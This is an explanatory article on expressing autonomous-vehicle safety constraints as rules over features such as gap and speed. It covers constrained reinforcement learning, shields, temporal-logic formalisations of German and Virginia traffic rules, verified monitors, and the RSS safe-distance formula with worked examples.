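# Writing safety constraints for autonomous vehicles and robots as rules over high-level features

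## What it means to write a safety rule in high-level features

A safety constraint is a condition that an autonomous vehicle or robot must never violate, whatever reward it would gain. For example, a car must not hit the vehicle ahead, a submarine must keep some distance from the seabed, and a drone must stay inside its permitted area. People can write such conditions as rules over high-level features, which are quantities and relations they can name and measure, such as the gap to the next vehicle. Engineers can also have software infer the conditions from examples of behaviour. One car following another is the simplest case for comparing the two approaches.

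### One constraint, three forms

A car's front camera produces a grid of brightness values, often a million or more per frame. A safety constraint defined directly on that grid would be a function that takes a frame and returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Nobody can write this function by hand, because the same dangerous gap produces different pixels at noon and at night, or behind a white van and a black one, and no single pixel means "too close". A neural network could approximate the function, but written out, the network would be a very long list of numerical weights.

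A person would write a rule over gap and speed. The simplest version requires the distance d to the vehicle ahead to be at least some minimum, d ≥ d_min. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) uses this inequality as its example of a traffic rule that a planner can enforce directly. A better version divides the gap by the speed at which it is closing and requires the resulting time to collision to be more than two seconds. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a small scene in which the ego vehicle (the one under control) moves at 5 metres per second towards the end of its lane and must branch left or right. On the right, there is a 5.5-metre gap to a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second. The gap closes at 3 metres per second, which puts a collision about 1.8 seconds away,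 so the right branch breaks the rule. On the left, the next vehicle also moves at 5 metres per second, so the gap does not shrink and the left branch satisfies the rule.

The remaining option is to infer the rule from recordings of competent driving. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as using expert demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints that the experts follow. In the usual set-up, described in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers assume they know what the expert was trying to achieve. They then fit a neural network that scores whole trajectories as permissible or not, adjusting it to make the recorded behaviour as likely as possible. *DRIVE* (2025) applies the idea to recorded road traffic. Its maps of forbidden zones start as scattered dots, and by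 the sixth pass through the data the zones begin to line up with real obstacles. For the car in traffic, the inferred boundary would lie somewhere below the gaps that the recorded drivers kept. Exactly where is hard to say, because demonstrations mostly show normal driving and seldom a recovery from danger, as *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. The same paper also makes the usual complaint that written rules are rigid.

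The rule over gap and speed is the only one of these three forms that a person can state and dispute directly. A traffic lawyer who thinks two seconds is too short for a wet road can point at the number and propose another. People can also challenge the rule's wording. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from the common-sense principle that a driver who hits someone from behind is responsible, then give a counterexample. Two cars creep up a hill, and the front one slows, rolls backward and strikes the one behind. The principle wrongly blames the rear driver, so they restrict it. The lawyer can also show that a pixel function or a fitted boundary gives a wrong verdict in a particular case, but neither has a line to amend. An engineer has to find more examples, retrain, and check whether the verdict changed.

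A learned boundary can also use high-level features. Its inputs can be gap and speed, for example, which at least lets people plot it. A written rule can be unclear even when its words are familiar. In the scene that Labzhaniia and colleagues built, which vehicle is "the vehicle ahead" depends on the branch the car takes, and their procedure for finding it must also include oncoming vehicles that may enter the lane.

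### The vocabulary

The gap, the two speeds and the lane are features. A predicate is a statement about features that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the gap is at least 20 metres". The simplest constraints require a predicate to hold at every moment, while others relate what happens at different moments. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give an example of each in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*: a water tank must never fall below one litre, and a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. They use "safety" in the logician's sense, that something bad should never happen. Any behaviour that breaks such a constraint does so at a definite point, and nothing that follows can repair it. "The car must never crash" is therefore a safety constraint, but "the car must eventually arrive" is not, because a late car may still arrive.

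A specification is the full set of written constraints, with the definitions, numbers and assumptions they depend on. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) cites the international standard's definition, a formulation detailed enough to serve as the definitive description for building or validating a system. A highway code is less detailed than that. Under Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, an overtaking driver should return to the left as soon as possible without cutting in, but the driver must judge what counts as cutting in. Drivers also should not pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. A program can't check this until someone specifies what the other driver might do.

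The controller, called a "policy" in reinforcement learning, is the program that chooses the steering and braking. A monitor runs beside it and checks whether a rule holds. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020), the monitor takes the positions of the safety-relevant objects and the controller's proposed action, and returns 1 or 0. If it returns 0, the software substitutes a safe action, which makes the monitor a shield. The controller still learns from the whole camera image, including things nobody has named. The rule only has to cover the few objects that affect safety, so people can write a constraint in high-level features without writing down how to drive.

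### Why the constraint stands apart from the reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards whatever brings a higher total. Hunt and colleagues object to the obvious way of making it safe, subtracting reward for dangerous actions, because they say it is hard to tune a reward to strike the correct trade-off between a pedestrian's life and battery efficiency.

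OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, describes a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. Suppose a completed trip earns 1, a crash halfway earns 0.5 minus the fine, and a parked car earns 0. With a fine of 0.4, a car that is sure to crash halfway still scores better than a parked one. Even with a fine of 10, driving scores better than parking if the car completes more than 9.5 trips per crash.

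Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test on published rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Of the nine rewards for which they could compute totals, seven scored a drive that ends in a crash above leaving the car parked. They also calculated how many kilometres per collision would make driving and parking score equally under each reward. Even under the strictest, a car at that break-even point would crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashes matter less, and all of them are research code from 2021 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about what companies use today. The more lasting finding is probably that all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned driving satisfied them.

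Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such tuning is unavoidable as long as safety sits inside the reward. A designer cannot look at a penalty and read off how the trained system will behave. If the penalty is too small the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large it may learn nothing at all. They want safety requirements to be separate, as constraints. In the formulation that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought to deep reinforcement learning, the reward stays as it is and each hazard gets its own cost function C with a limit d:

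choose the policy π with the highest expected reward J(π), among those whose expected cost J_C(π) ≤ d for every C.

For the car with the fines, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

However, the limit d applies to an average over many runs, so a policy can respect it and still crash occasionally. Counting 1 for each collision and setting d to zero would rule out collisions in theory, since the average is zero only when collisions have zero probability. But Achiam and colleagues guarantee only that each training step comes close to satisfying the limits. Alshiekh and colleagues enforce rules that must never be broken, and "must not hit the vehicle ahead" is a rule of this kind.

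Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there produces an unsafe machine just as a mistake in the reward would. Ray and colleagues answer, partly by conjecture, that prohibitions are easier to learn and to carry from one task to the next. A rule against striking a human, for example, applies whatever the robot is assembling. This is a good argument about reuse, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a reusable constraint can still be wrong. Keeping constraints apart from the reward does let people find the safety requirement and argue about it without first having to separate it from fuel, comfort and arrival time.

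### Where the approach comes from

Computer scientists were translating statutes such as the British Nationality Act into logic decades before anyone did it for self-driving cars. In 2015, Rizaldi and Althoff applied the idea to motorway driving in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*. Their motive was liability, since nobody can hold a car responsible for a collision if someone can prove that it always obeyed the traffic rules. They used a short list of rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, including one that requires enough distance to avoid a collision when a vehicle brakes in an emergency. Their features were position, orientation, speed, acceleration, lane and brake light. Vanholme and colleagues had already analysed the convention's highway rules in detail, as *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) recounts.

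In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with formulas for safe distances. They argued that test mileage alone could not establish safety, because a fleet would have to drive some 30 billion miles to support a claim of one fatality per billion hours, and then start again after any change to the planning software. The same year, Achiam and colleagues adapted constrained decision processes, which Altman had set out in 1999, to neural-network controllers, and Alshiekh and colleagues added a shield to a learning program. *Brain-SAD* (2026) describes constrained reinforcement learning as the major form of safe reinforcement learning for driving. Efforts to encode traffic law have moved more slowly. Manas and colleagues call encoding an entire traffic code arduous, and find that researchers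 often start with a subset such as highway rules.

### Two claims and six parts

The case for written constraints rests on the claims that domain experts can state the rules without knowing formal logic, and that they can audit the rules in force by reading them and judging whether they are right.

Driving lessons suggest that people already have a vocabulary of high-level features. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that an instructor tells the learner to follow the car in front, instead of prescribing a distance of 13.7 metres at the current speed and then an acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared. But this vocabulary isn't precise enough for a machine. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, by Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, describes a law that refers to "maintaining safe distance" and a vehicle whose behaviour consists of positions,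 velocities and accelerations, so someone has to translate one into the other. In October 2026, Labzhaniia and colleagues still needed a programmer for this. Their users compose rules in the programming language Haskell, which someone who doesn't program, such as a ship's officer, would struggle to use. A notation for end users remains future work.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that systems developed from data lack transparency, and that people need to know the reason if an autonomous vehicle kills someone. A written rule can give auditors that reason, provided they understand the rule's consequences and the software actually applies it.

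Even if both claims are true, the car could still hit the vehicle ahead, because the rules are only one of six parts of a working system. Someone must also define the features, including which vehicle counts as "ahead", and set the numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set values such as how hard the car in front might brake, because if the value is too cautious, cars must treat every car in front as if it were standing still, and traffic no longer flows. Priorities determine which rule gives way when the only way to avoid a collision is to cross a solid line.

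Enforcement applies the specification to a controller that learned to drive by other means, and it has to act early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge because no action can prevent the violation once it is visible.

The last part is perception, which supplies the features from sensor data. Hunt and colleagues assume that their detector places every relevant object within a known distance ε of its true position, and their example rule adds ε to the separation it requires. This margin can cover an error such as placing a vehicle half a metre too far away, but it doesn't help if the detector misses the vehicle, because the rule over gap and speed is then still satisfied until the collision.

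## Turning a traffic rule into a formula a computer can check

Virginia's traffic code forbids drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", given the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the condition of the highway. A police officer can apply that rule as written, but a program needs "following" and "reasonable" defined in terms of the data it has. Someone has to decide which measurements describe the scene, which vehicle the car is following, how near is too near, and how long the car must stay that near before it counts as following. The resulting formula is often only a line or two long, but these definitions take most of the work and contain most of what a lawyer might dispute.

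### Describing the road

The usual starting point is a map of lanes. In MakSafe, Labzhaniia and colleagues describe each lane by a road number, its start and end in metres, its sideways position on the road and its direction of travel. They then build a lane graph by linking any two lanes where a vehicle can drive from one into the other. Each vehicle has a position along a lane, a speed and an acceleration. It also has a list of lanes it has begun to enter and a list of lanes it hasn't fully left. The lists are needed because a car changing lanes is in two lanes at once, and the computer must still be able to check a rule about "the same lane" during the change.

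*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar map for German motorways. It divides the road into lanelets, short pieces with a left and a right edge, and labels each as main carriageway, ramp or shoulder. It then defines relations between vehicles geometrically. Two vehicles are in the same lane if their bodies overlap at least one common lane. One is in front of the other if its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper.

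A scene graph stores each object as a node and each relation as an arrow from one node to another. *SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on safe driving, uses arrows such as "is in", "to the right of" and "controls traffic of", along with distance bands such as "within 7 metres". Nodes can also have attributes, such as the colour of a traffic light. Toledo compared scene graphs with two other formats: a list of objects with their 3D positions, which doesn't record which traffic light governs which lane, and a description in English, which may leave out the colour of the light.

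With a scene graph, a program evaluates a predicate by querying the graph. To find out whether a red light applies to the car, the program collects the red lights, follows their "controls traffic of" arrows to a set of lanes, and checks whether the car's lane is in that set.

### Which vehicle is in front?

MakSafe has to search for "the vehicle in front". For each route the car could take within a time limit, the program looks for vehicles ahead in the car's lane and for oncoming vehicles that may enter that lane before the car leaves it. If it finds none, it repeats the search for each lane the car could enter next. The result is a set of vehicles, each recorded with the route and the time for which it counts as being in front.

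In the scene with the ending lane, the right branch breaks the two-second rule and the left branch satisfies it, because each has a different vehicle in front. MakSafe checks the rule by comparing positions, without dividing the gap by the closing speed. After two seconds on the right branch, the car's front would be 5 metres into the new lane and the slower vehicle's rear only 4.5 metres in, so the two would overlap. The vehicle on the left starts from the same position as the slower one, but it is faster, so its rear would be at 10.5 metres by then.

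Labzhaniia and colleagues also tried slowing the car to 2 metres per second before it branches. Its front bumper is 5 metres from the end of its lane, so it needs 2.5 seconds to get there. This is longer than the two-second limit, so no vehicle counts as being in front and the program reports no violation.

MakSafe explores different choices for the car itself but assumes that every other vehicle keeps its present acceleration. Labzhaniia and colleagues acknowledge that all of these verdicts hold only under that forecast. If the driver on the left brakes at 8 metres per second squared just after the check, that vehicle stops within 1.6 metres, and the car would hit it about 1.4 seconds after the check, even on the branch that had passed. The assumption keeps a single check to between 23 and 61 microseconds with 10 to 50 vehicles nearby, whereas exploring every choice by every driver would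 greatly increase the number of cases. Safe-distance formulas avoid the problem by assuming in advance that the vehicle ahead may brake hard.

### Rules that relate different moments

The two-second rule looks a short way ahead from one scene. Many traffic rules concern the order or duration of events, and for these researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then":

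- **Always** (written G, for "globally"): G φ is true if the statement φ holds at every moment from now on.
- **Eventually** (F, for "future"): F φ is true if φ holds at some moment from now on.
- **Until** (U): φ U ψ is true if ψ holds at some moment, and φ holds at every moment before that.
- **Next** (X): X φ is true if φ holds at the next time step.

Toledo's stop-sign rule uses "until". Once a stop sign begins to control the car's lane, the statement "the sign controls my lane" must stay true until "I have stopped" becomes true. If the car drives through without stopping, the first statement becomes false before the second becomes true, so the formula is false. An extra clause covers recordings that end while the car is still approaching the sign.

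Versions of temporal logic differ in how they treat time and quantities. Linear temporal logic, which *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* applies to dual carriageways, represents time only as a sequence of steps. To require that a car stand still for three seconds at 20 frames per second, an engineer has to link 60 statements, one for each frame. Metric temporal logic attaches a time interval to each operator, so G[0, 3 s] φ means that φ holds throughout the next three seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) also has intervals, and its predicates are inequalities over measured quantities, such as gap ≥ 20 metres.

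Because STL keeps the measurements, it can return a margin as well as true or false. This number is called robustness. It is positive when the behaviour satisfies the formula and negative when the behaviour violates it. Take the rule "always keep a gap of at least 20 metres" and four measured gaps of 30, 26, 22 and 18 metres. Subtracting 20 from each gives margins of 10, 6, 2 and −2. "Always" is only as good as its worst moment, so the robustness is the smallest of these, −2. For "eventually have a gap of at least 20 metres" the best moment decides, and the robustness is 10. Writing ρ for robustness, the standard definitions are:

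- ρ(x ≥ c) = x − c
- ρ(not φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ and ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- ρ(φ or ψ) = the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- ρ(always φ) = the smallest value of ρ(φ) over the interval
- ρ(eventually φ) = the largest value of ρ(φ) over the interval

"Until" combines these. For each moment at which ψ could start to hold, the program takes the smaller of ψ's margin at that moment and φ's smallest margin before it. The robustness is the largest of these values.

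Manas and colleagues consider the margin useful for laws that require something like a "sufficient" distance. But it loses information, since a car that stays at 18 metres for the whole drive scores −2, the same as one that drops to 18 metres only at the last measurement. A rule that combines a gap with a speed limit also compares metres with metres per second, so someone has to put the two margins on a common scale for the smaller one to be meaningful.

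### The German motorway rules

Maierhofer and colleagues first collected the legal requirements from the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and consultations with lawyers. They then rewrote each rule in precise ordinary language, including when it applies, so that lawyers could check it before it was translated into logic. Finally, they extracted predicates from that text and combined them into a formula in metric temporal logic.

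For the rule on following distance, the rewritten text requires a car to keep enough distance behind the vehicles in its lane to avoid a collision even if one or several of them suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car must restore the distance within a set time, for which the researchers chose three seconds. With shortened names, the formula is:

G ( same-lane(ego, other) ∧ in-front(ego, other) ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] ( cut-in(other, ego) ∧ P ¬cut-in(other, ego) ) ⇒ safe-distance(ego, other) )

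Its parts are as follows.

- **G** makes everything inside the outer brackets hold at every moment.
- **∧** is "and", **¬** is "not", and **⇒** is "if … then". Everything to the left of the arrow is the condition, and the requirement is on the right.
- **same-lane** and **in-front** are the geometric relations between bodies and bumpers. Here "other" is the vehicle in front.
- **cut-in** is true when the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, shares a lane with the ego vehicle, and is heading towards the ego vehicle's side.
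- **P** means "at the previous moment". A vehicle that is cutting in now and wasn't a moment ago has just started, so the inner brackets pick out the start of a cut-in.
- **O[0, 3 s]** means "at least once in the last three seconds". With ¬ in front, no cut-in may have started in that time.
- **safe-distance** is true when the gap exceeds a minimum that depends on both speeds, the braking each vehicle is capable of and a reaction time.

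The formula requires the car to be at a safe distance, at every moment, from any vehicle that is ahead of it in the same lane and did not start cutting in during the last three seconds. The monitor evaluates the formula for each vehicle within sensor range in turn, so it does not have to pick one as the vehicle in front.

For the first three seconds after a cut-in begins, the formula also doesn't restrict how close the car can get to the vehicle that cut in. In the plain-language version, the car recovers its distance during this time, but a car that sped up towards the other vehicle and then braked just before the three seconds ran out would still satisfy the formula.

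The researchers had to choose numerical thresholds for other predicates. A car is in congestion when at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are moving at no more than 2.78 metres per second (10 km/h). It holds up traffic if it drives at least 15 metres per second (54 km/h) slower than it could. A vehicle is making a U-turn when it points more than 90 degrees away from the direction of the lane.

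The paper sets out nine rules. Maierhofer and colleagues checked eight of them on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 77.9% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.8% |
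| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left, with exceptions | 99.2% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| Do not move into the rightmost lane when a vehicle is about to join it | not tested |
| All eight tested rules together | 36.6% |

The perfect scores are weak evidence that the formulas would catch a violation. No vehicle in the recordings stopped, reversed or had to form an emergency lane, and a rule of the form "if A, then B" is true if A never happens. The scores do show that the formulas raised no false alarms in ordinary traffic.

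The low score for safe distance is more interesting because the test was lenient. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer better than a person, and a longer reaction time would have required larger gaps. More than a third of these drivers still failed, probably partly because some were breaking the law and partly because the formula is stricter than a court would be. The recordings cannot show how much each explains the result. An autonomous car that obeyed the formula would drive differently from much of the traffic around it.

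The untested rule applies when a vehicle on the ramp "is about to enter" the motorway. The formula expresses this with "eventually", meaning that the vehicle is on the main carriageway at some later moment. A monitor can check this in a recording, which includes the later moments, but a car on the road would have to predict it. Maierhofer and colleagues left checking rules during a drive for future work.

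### Intersections

Two years later, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the method to five rules in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. The rules cover stopping at a stop sign, obeying traffic lights, giving way to traffic from the right, respecting priority signs, and giving way when turning left. Right of way between two vehicles depends on the signs each one faces and the direction each one takes, and the researchers turned it into a table of numbers. A driver at a stop sign has priority 1, one at a give-way sign 2, and one without a sign 3, while the signs for priority roads mostly give 4 or 5 depending on the direction of travel. The vehicle with the higher number goes first, and if the numbers are equal, the one from the right does.

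To keep the problem manageable, they assumed intersections with no pedestrians, cyclists, buses or trams, no police officer directing traffic, and nothing blocking the car's view. These are large omissions for city driving, where many of the difficult cases involve pedestrians or cyclists.

At two recorded intersections, almost all vehicles respected priority and gave way when turning left. About 90% complied with the stop-sign rule, but this figure includes the many vehicles that never passed a stop sign, so the rate among those that did was lower. Drivers tended to roll slowly over the line or stop on or just past it. In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. Maierhofer and colleagues also built scenes by hand for every rule, because recordings may not contain the situations a rule covers.

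German regulations require a driver facing a stop sign to stop and give way. The German formula requires the car to have stood still, defined as moving slower than 0.1 metres per second, for three seconds with the line less than one metre ahead. The researchers chose all three numbers themselves. Toledo's formula for Virginia only requires a stop at some point while the sign controls the lane. A car that stops for one second ten metres before the line and then drives through would therefore pass Toledo's check but fail the German one. Toledo acknowledges that satisfying the formula is necessary but not sufficient for obeying the law.

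### Proving that the definitions do what they should

A formula can be correct while the code behind one of its predicates is wrong. Rizaldi and colleagues tried to rule this out for the German law on overtaking. They began with formulas whose predicates stay close to the legal text, and defined each predicate through geometry and motion afterwards. The law became three formulas:

- G (begin-overtaking ⇒ safe-distance-to-rear)
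- G (merging ⇔ safe-to-return)
- G (finish-overtaking ⇒ safe-distance-to-rear)

The first formula represents the rule that a driver pulling out must not endanger anyone behind. Courts have accepted that the driver behind may have to slow down, provided this can happen safely, so the researchers read "endanger" as failing to keep a safe distance. The middle formula represents the duty to return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible", and its double arrow means that the car merges when, and only when, it is safe. The last formula protects the vehicle that the car has just passed.

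The definition of "overtaking" uses four points in time: the car touches the lane divider, is fully in the left lane, touches the divider again, and is fully back in its original lane. Rizaldi and colleagues wrote these definitions in Isabelle, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. They proved that the lane-change detection program reports the right moments and that the safe-distance check returns "true" exactly when no collision can follow under the stated assumptions about braking and reaction time. Isabelle then generated the monitoring code from the proved definitions. The proofs don't fully guarantee that this code is correct, because the code generator could contain errors and the researchers' example used rounded numbers in place of exact real numbers.

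The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated drive by a published motion planner. The car, travelling at 16.7 metres per second, overtook a vehicle moving at 11.1, and the manoeuvre ran from 0.8 to 8.4 seconds. The drive passed every rule except the one about returning as soon as possible. That rule used a double arrow, meaning "if and only if", so the car had to begin merging the instant the gap became large enough, and the planner did not do this. When the researchers weakened the rule so that the car may merge only if it is safe, the drive passed.

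A car that stays in the left lane forever would satisfy the weaker rule, so the rule leaves out the duty that the law was expressing. Rizaldi and colleagues suggest a better repair, which is to use a logic with time intervals and require the car to merge within a set period. The definition of overtaking has a similar loophole. A car that pulls out and never returns has not completed the four steps, so it has not "overtaken", and the rule about endangering those behind would not apply to its lane change. The proofs cannot catch this because they only establish that the code matches the definitions, and people still have to judge whether the definitions match the law.

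### Keeping track of the same vehicle

A rule about following has to track which vehicle the car is close to, as *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) shows with an example. Suppose a monitor reads a scene graph at each time step and reports a violation if the car is too close to some vehicle at two steps in a row. The car is too close behind a van, changes lanes to overtake, and is then too close behind another vehicle. The monitor reports that the car has been following too closely, although it never followed either vehicle. This happens because the query on the scene graph returned only "true" at each step, without identifying the vehicle.

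Formulas over separate scene graphs can't fix this in general, because an engineer would have to write one for each vehicle, and nobody knows beforehand how many vehicles the car will meet. The researchers' language, SceneFlow, adds variables that stand for the same object throughout. The rule then requires that, for every vehicle e, the car is not too close to e at two consecutive steps. The monitor checks this separately for each vehicle, so the van and the other vehicle no longer get mixed up.

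Right-of-way rules depend even more on keeping track of particular objects. At an intersection with stop signs, the vehicle that arrives second must wait until the one that arrived first has left. The formula has variables for the two vehicles and the intersection, and uses "until" to express the waiting. Without variables, the monitor could check that the car waited for some vehicle, but not that it waited for the right one. The monitor also has to keep track of particular objects for rules about passing a cyclist, or about leaving an intersection in the lane that matches the one the car came from.

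To see how common such rules are, the researchers reviewed all 207 sections of the traffic chapter of Virginia's code and judged that 114 apply to autonomous vehicles. Queries on separate scenes, combined with temporal logic, can fully express 87 of these, or 76%. Another 23, including 5 of the 12 sections on right of way, require the monitor to track particular objects. SceneFlow can express those as well, for a total of 110, or 96%. The remaining four are too vague for any logic to express. One of them is the section on reckless driving, which forbids driving "in a manner so as to endanger" people or property.

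The researchers then monitored three research driving systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. In 30 test runs, the systems failed to yield at intersections 34 times, and the other simulated vehicles failed to yield 69 times. These failures are not very surprising, because none of the systems had been built to meet the formulas. The counts also depend on how arrival at an intersection is defined. In a separate recorded scene, the monitor flagged three failures to yield, all because a vehicle had stopped several metres short of the line and so had not taken its place in the order.

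The number of copies needed for tracking grows with the number of objects and variables. For one rule with three variables, a direct implementation would have needed about 10^28,000 copies over the whole study, and optimisation cut this to about 10^8. When the rules ran in parallel and the monitor checked only the car itself, it finished within half a second on 99.63% of frames, but the slowest frame took 13.46 seconds. Evaluation slows down as the number of objects grows, so the monitor is most likely to be late at busy intersections, where right of way matters most.

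The 96% figure measures only what the language can express once somebody has supplied the predicates. The meaning of "too close" depends on the program that builds the scene graph. For one test of the following rule, the researchers counted half a second behind a vehicle as following. They considered this unreasonably strict, but with 2.5 seconds they found no violations. Toledo took distance bands of 4 and 7 metres from earlier scene-graph software, and notes that the law gives no values. Those distances may be sensible in a slow queue, but at 30 metres per second a car covers 7 metres in less than a quarter of a second.

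## Calculating a safe distance

A safe following distance depends on speed, so a rule can't set one fixed number of metres. In *Safety distance*, on oesterreich.gv.at, the Austrian government advises drivers to stay far enough back to be able to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based the first rule of RSS on the same idea and worked out how many metres it implies.

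### From braking to metres

Suppose the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind needs some time to react, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that time. Then it brakes too, and both come to a stop. Apart from the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, v_r and v_f, the calculation needs four assumptions:

- ρ, the follower's reaction time
- a, the most the follower may accelerate while it reacts
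- b_min, the braking that the follower guarantees afterwards
- b_max, the hardest braking to expect from the leader

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops, so the leader travels v_f²/2b_max. The follower travels v_rρ + ½aρ² while it reacts, which brings its speed to v_r + aρ, and then another (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min. The gap has to cover the difference:

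d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max

If the result is negative, d_min is zero. The formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, which is enough as long as b_max is larger than b_min. In that case, after the two speeds become equal, the leader is the slower vehicle, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

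Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 1 second, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower travels 26 metres while it reacts and about 91 metres while it brakes, or about 117 metres in all. The leader stops after about 39 metres, so the minimum safe gap is about 78 metres. The table changes one assumption at a time.

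| Assumption changed | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 m | 3.1 |
| Reaction time of 0.5 s | 58 m | 2.3 |
| No acceleration while reacting | 64 m | 2.6 |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 48 m | 1.9 |
| Leader brakes at 12 m/s² | 91 m | 3.6 |
| Leader stops instantly | 117 m | 4.7 |

Better brakes on the follower shorten the safe distance the most in this example, but the shorter gap is safe only if the brakes achieve the assumed deceleration. If the car keeps the 48-metre gap but brakes at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, in the worst case it hits the stationary leader at about 56 km/h.

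### What the guarantee covers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is below d_min, and they define a "proper response" to it. During the reaction time, the follower may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped.

They prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the one in front. The car starts from rest in a safe situation. No collision can happen until the situation becomes dangerous, and at that moment the gap is still just long enough for the proper response to work. The response ends with either a safe gap or the car at a standstill, and the same argument then applies again.

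When many vehicles are nearby, the software calculates a limit on the car's acceleration for each one and applies the strictest. This works because the basic responses only require braking. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The proof depends on the leader braking no harder than b_max and not rolling backwards. If the leader in the example brakes at 12 m/s² instead of 8, the follower at 78 metres can run into it at about 37 km/h, even though the follower did everything RSS requires. RSS therefore also requires the leader never to brake harder than b_max. Under this rule, a car that could stop from 25 metres per second in 26 metres must take 39, and it could hit a child in the extra 13 metres. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) warn in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that too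 strict a limit on braking would cause more collisions of other kinds.

Even a perfect driver can't avoid every accident. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with vehicles on all sides, cannot stop one of them from steering into it. RSS guarantees that nobody collides if all road users respond properly and its assumptions hold. If two vehicles in plain view of each other collide, at least one of them failed to respond properly and is responsible under RSS.

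Others have since checked the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the rule for following distance safe and optimal in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with decisions. Koopman and colleagues confirmed the formula for common situations but found that it fails when the follower has the better brakes. Suppose the follower in the example can brake at 8 m/s² and the leader only at 3. The follower would stop far short of the leader's stopping point, so the formula returns a minimum gap of zero. But the follower keeps closing in while it reacts and for a second after it starts to brake, so it needs a gap of 5 metres to avoid hitting the leader during that time. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the leader brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for it.

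Engineers writing a proof must also state assumptions that a plain requirement leaves out. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) began with the requirement that a car keep a safe distance from objects in front so that it avoids a collision at all times. They considered this too general to verify, so they replaced it with the rule that the car must not exceed a critical speed at or beyond a critical position. They also had to state the limits on acceleration and braking and the time between the controller's decisions. They verified five versions of the controller and found that small changes to its decision logic created new dangerous cases.

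### Cutting in, right of way and hidden road users

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues phrase the other four RSS rules as common sense: do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can without causing another.

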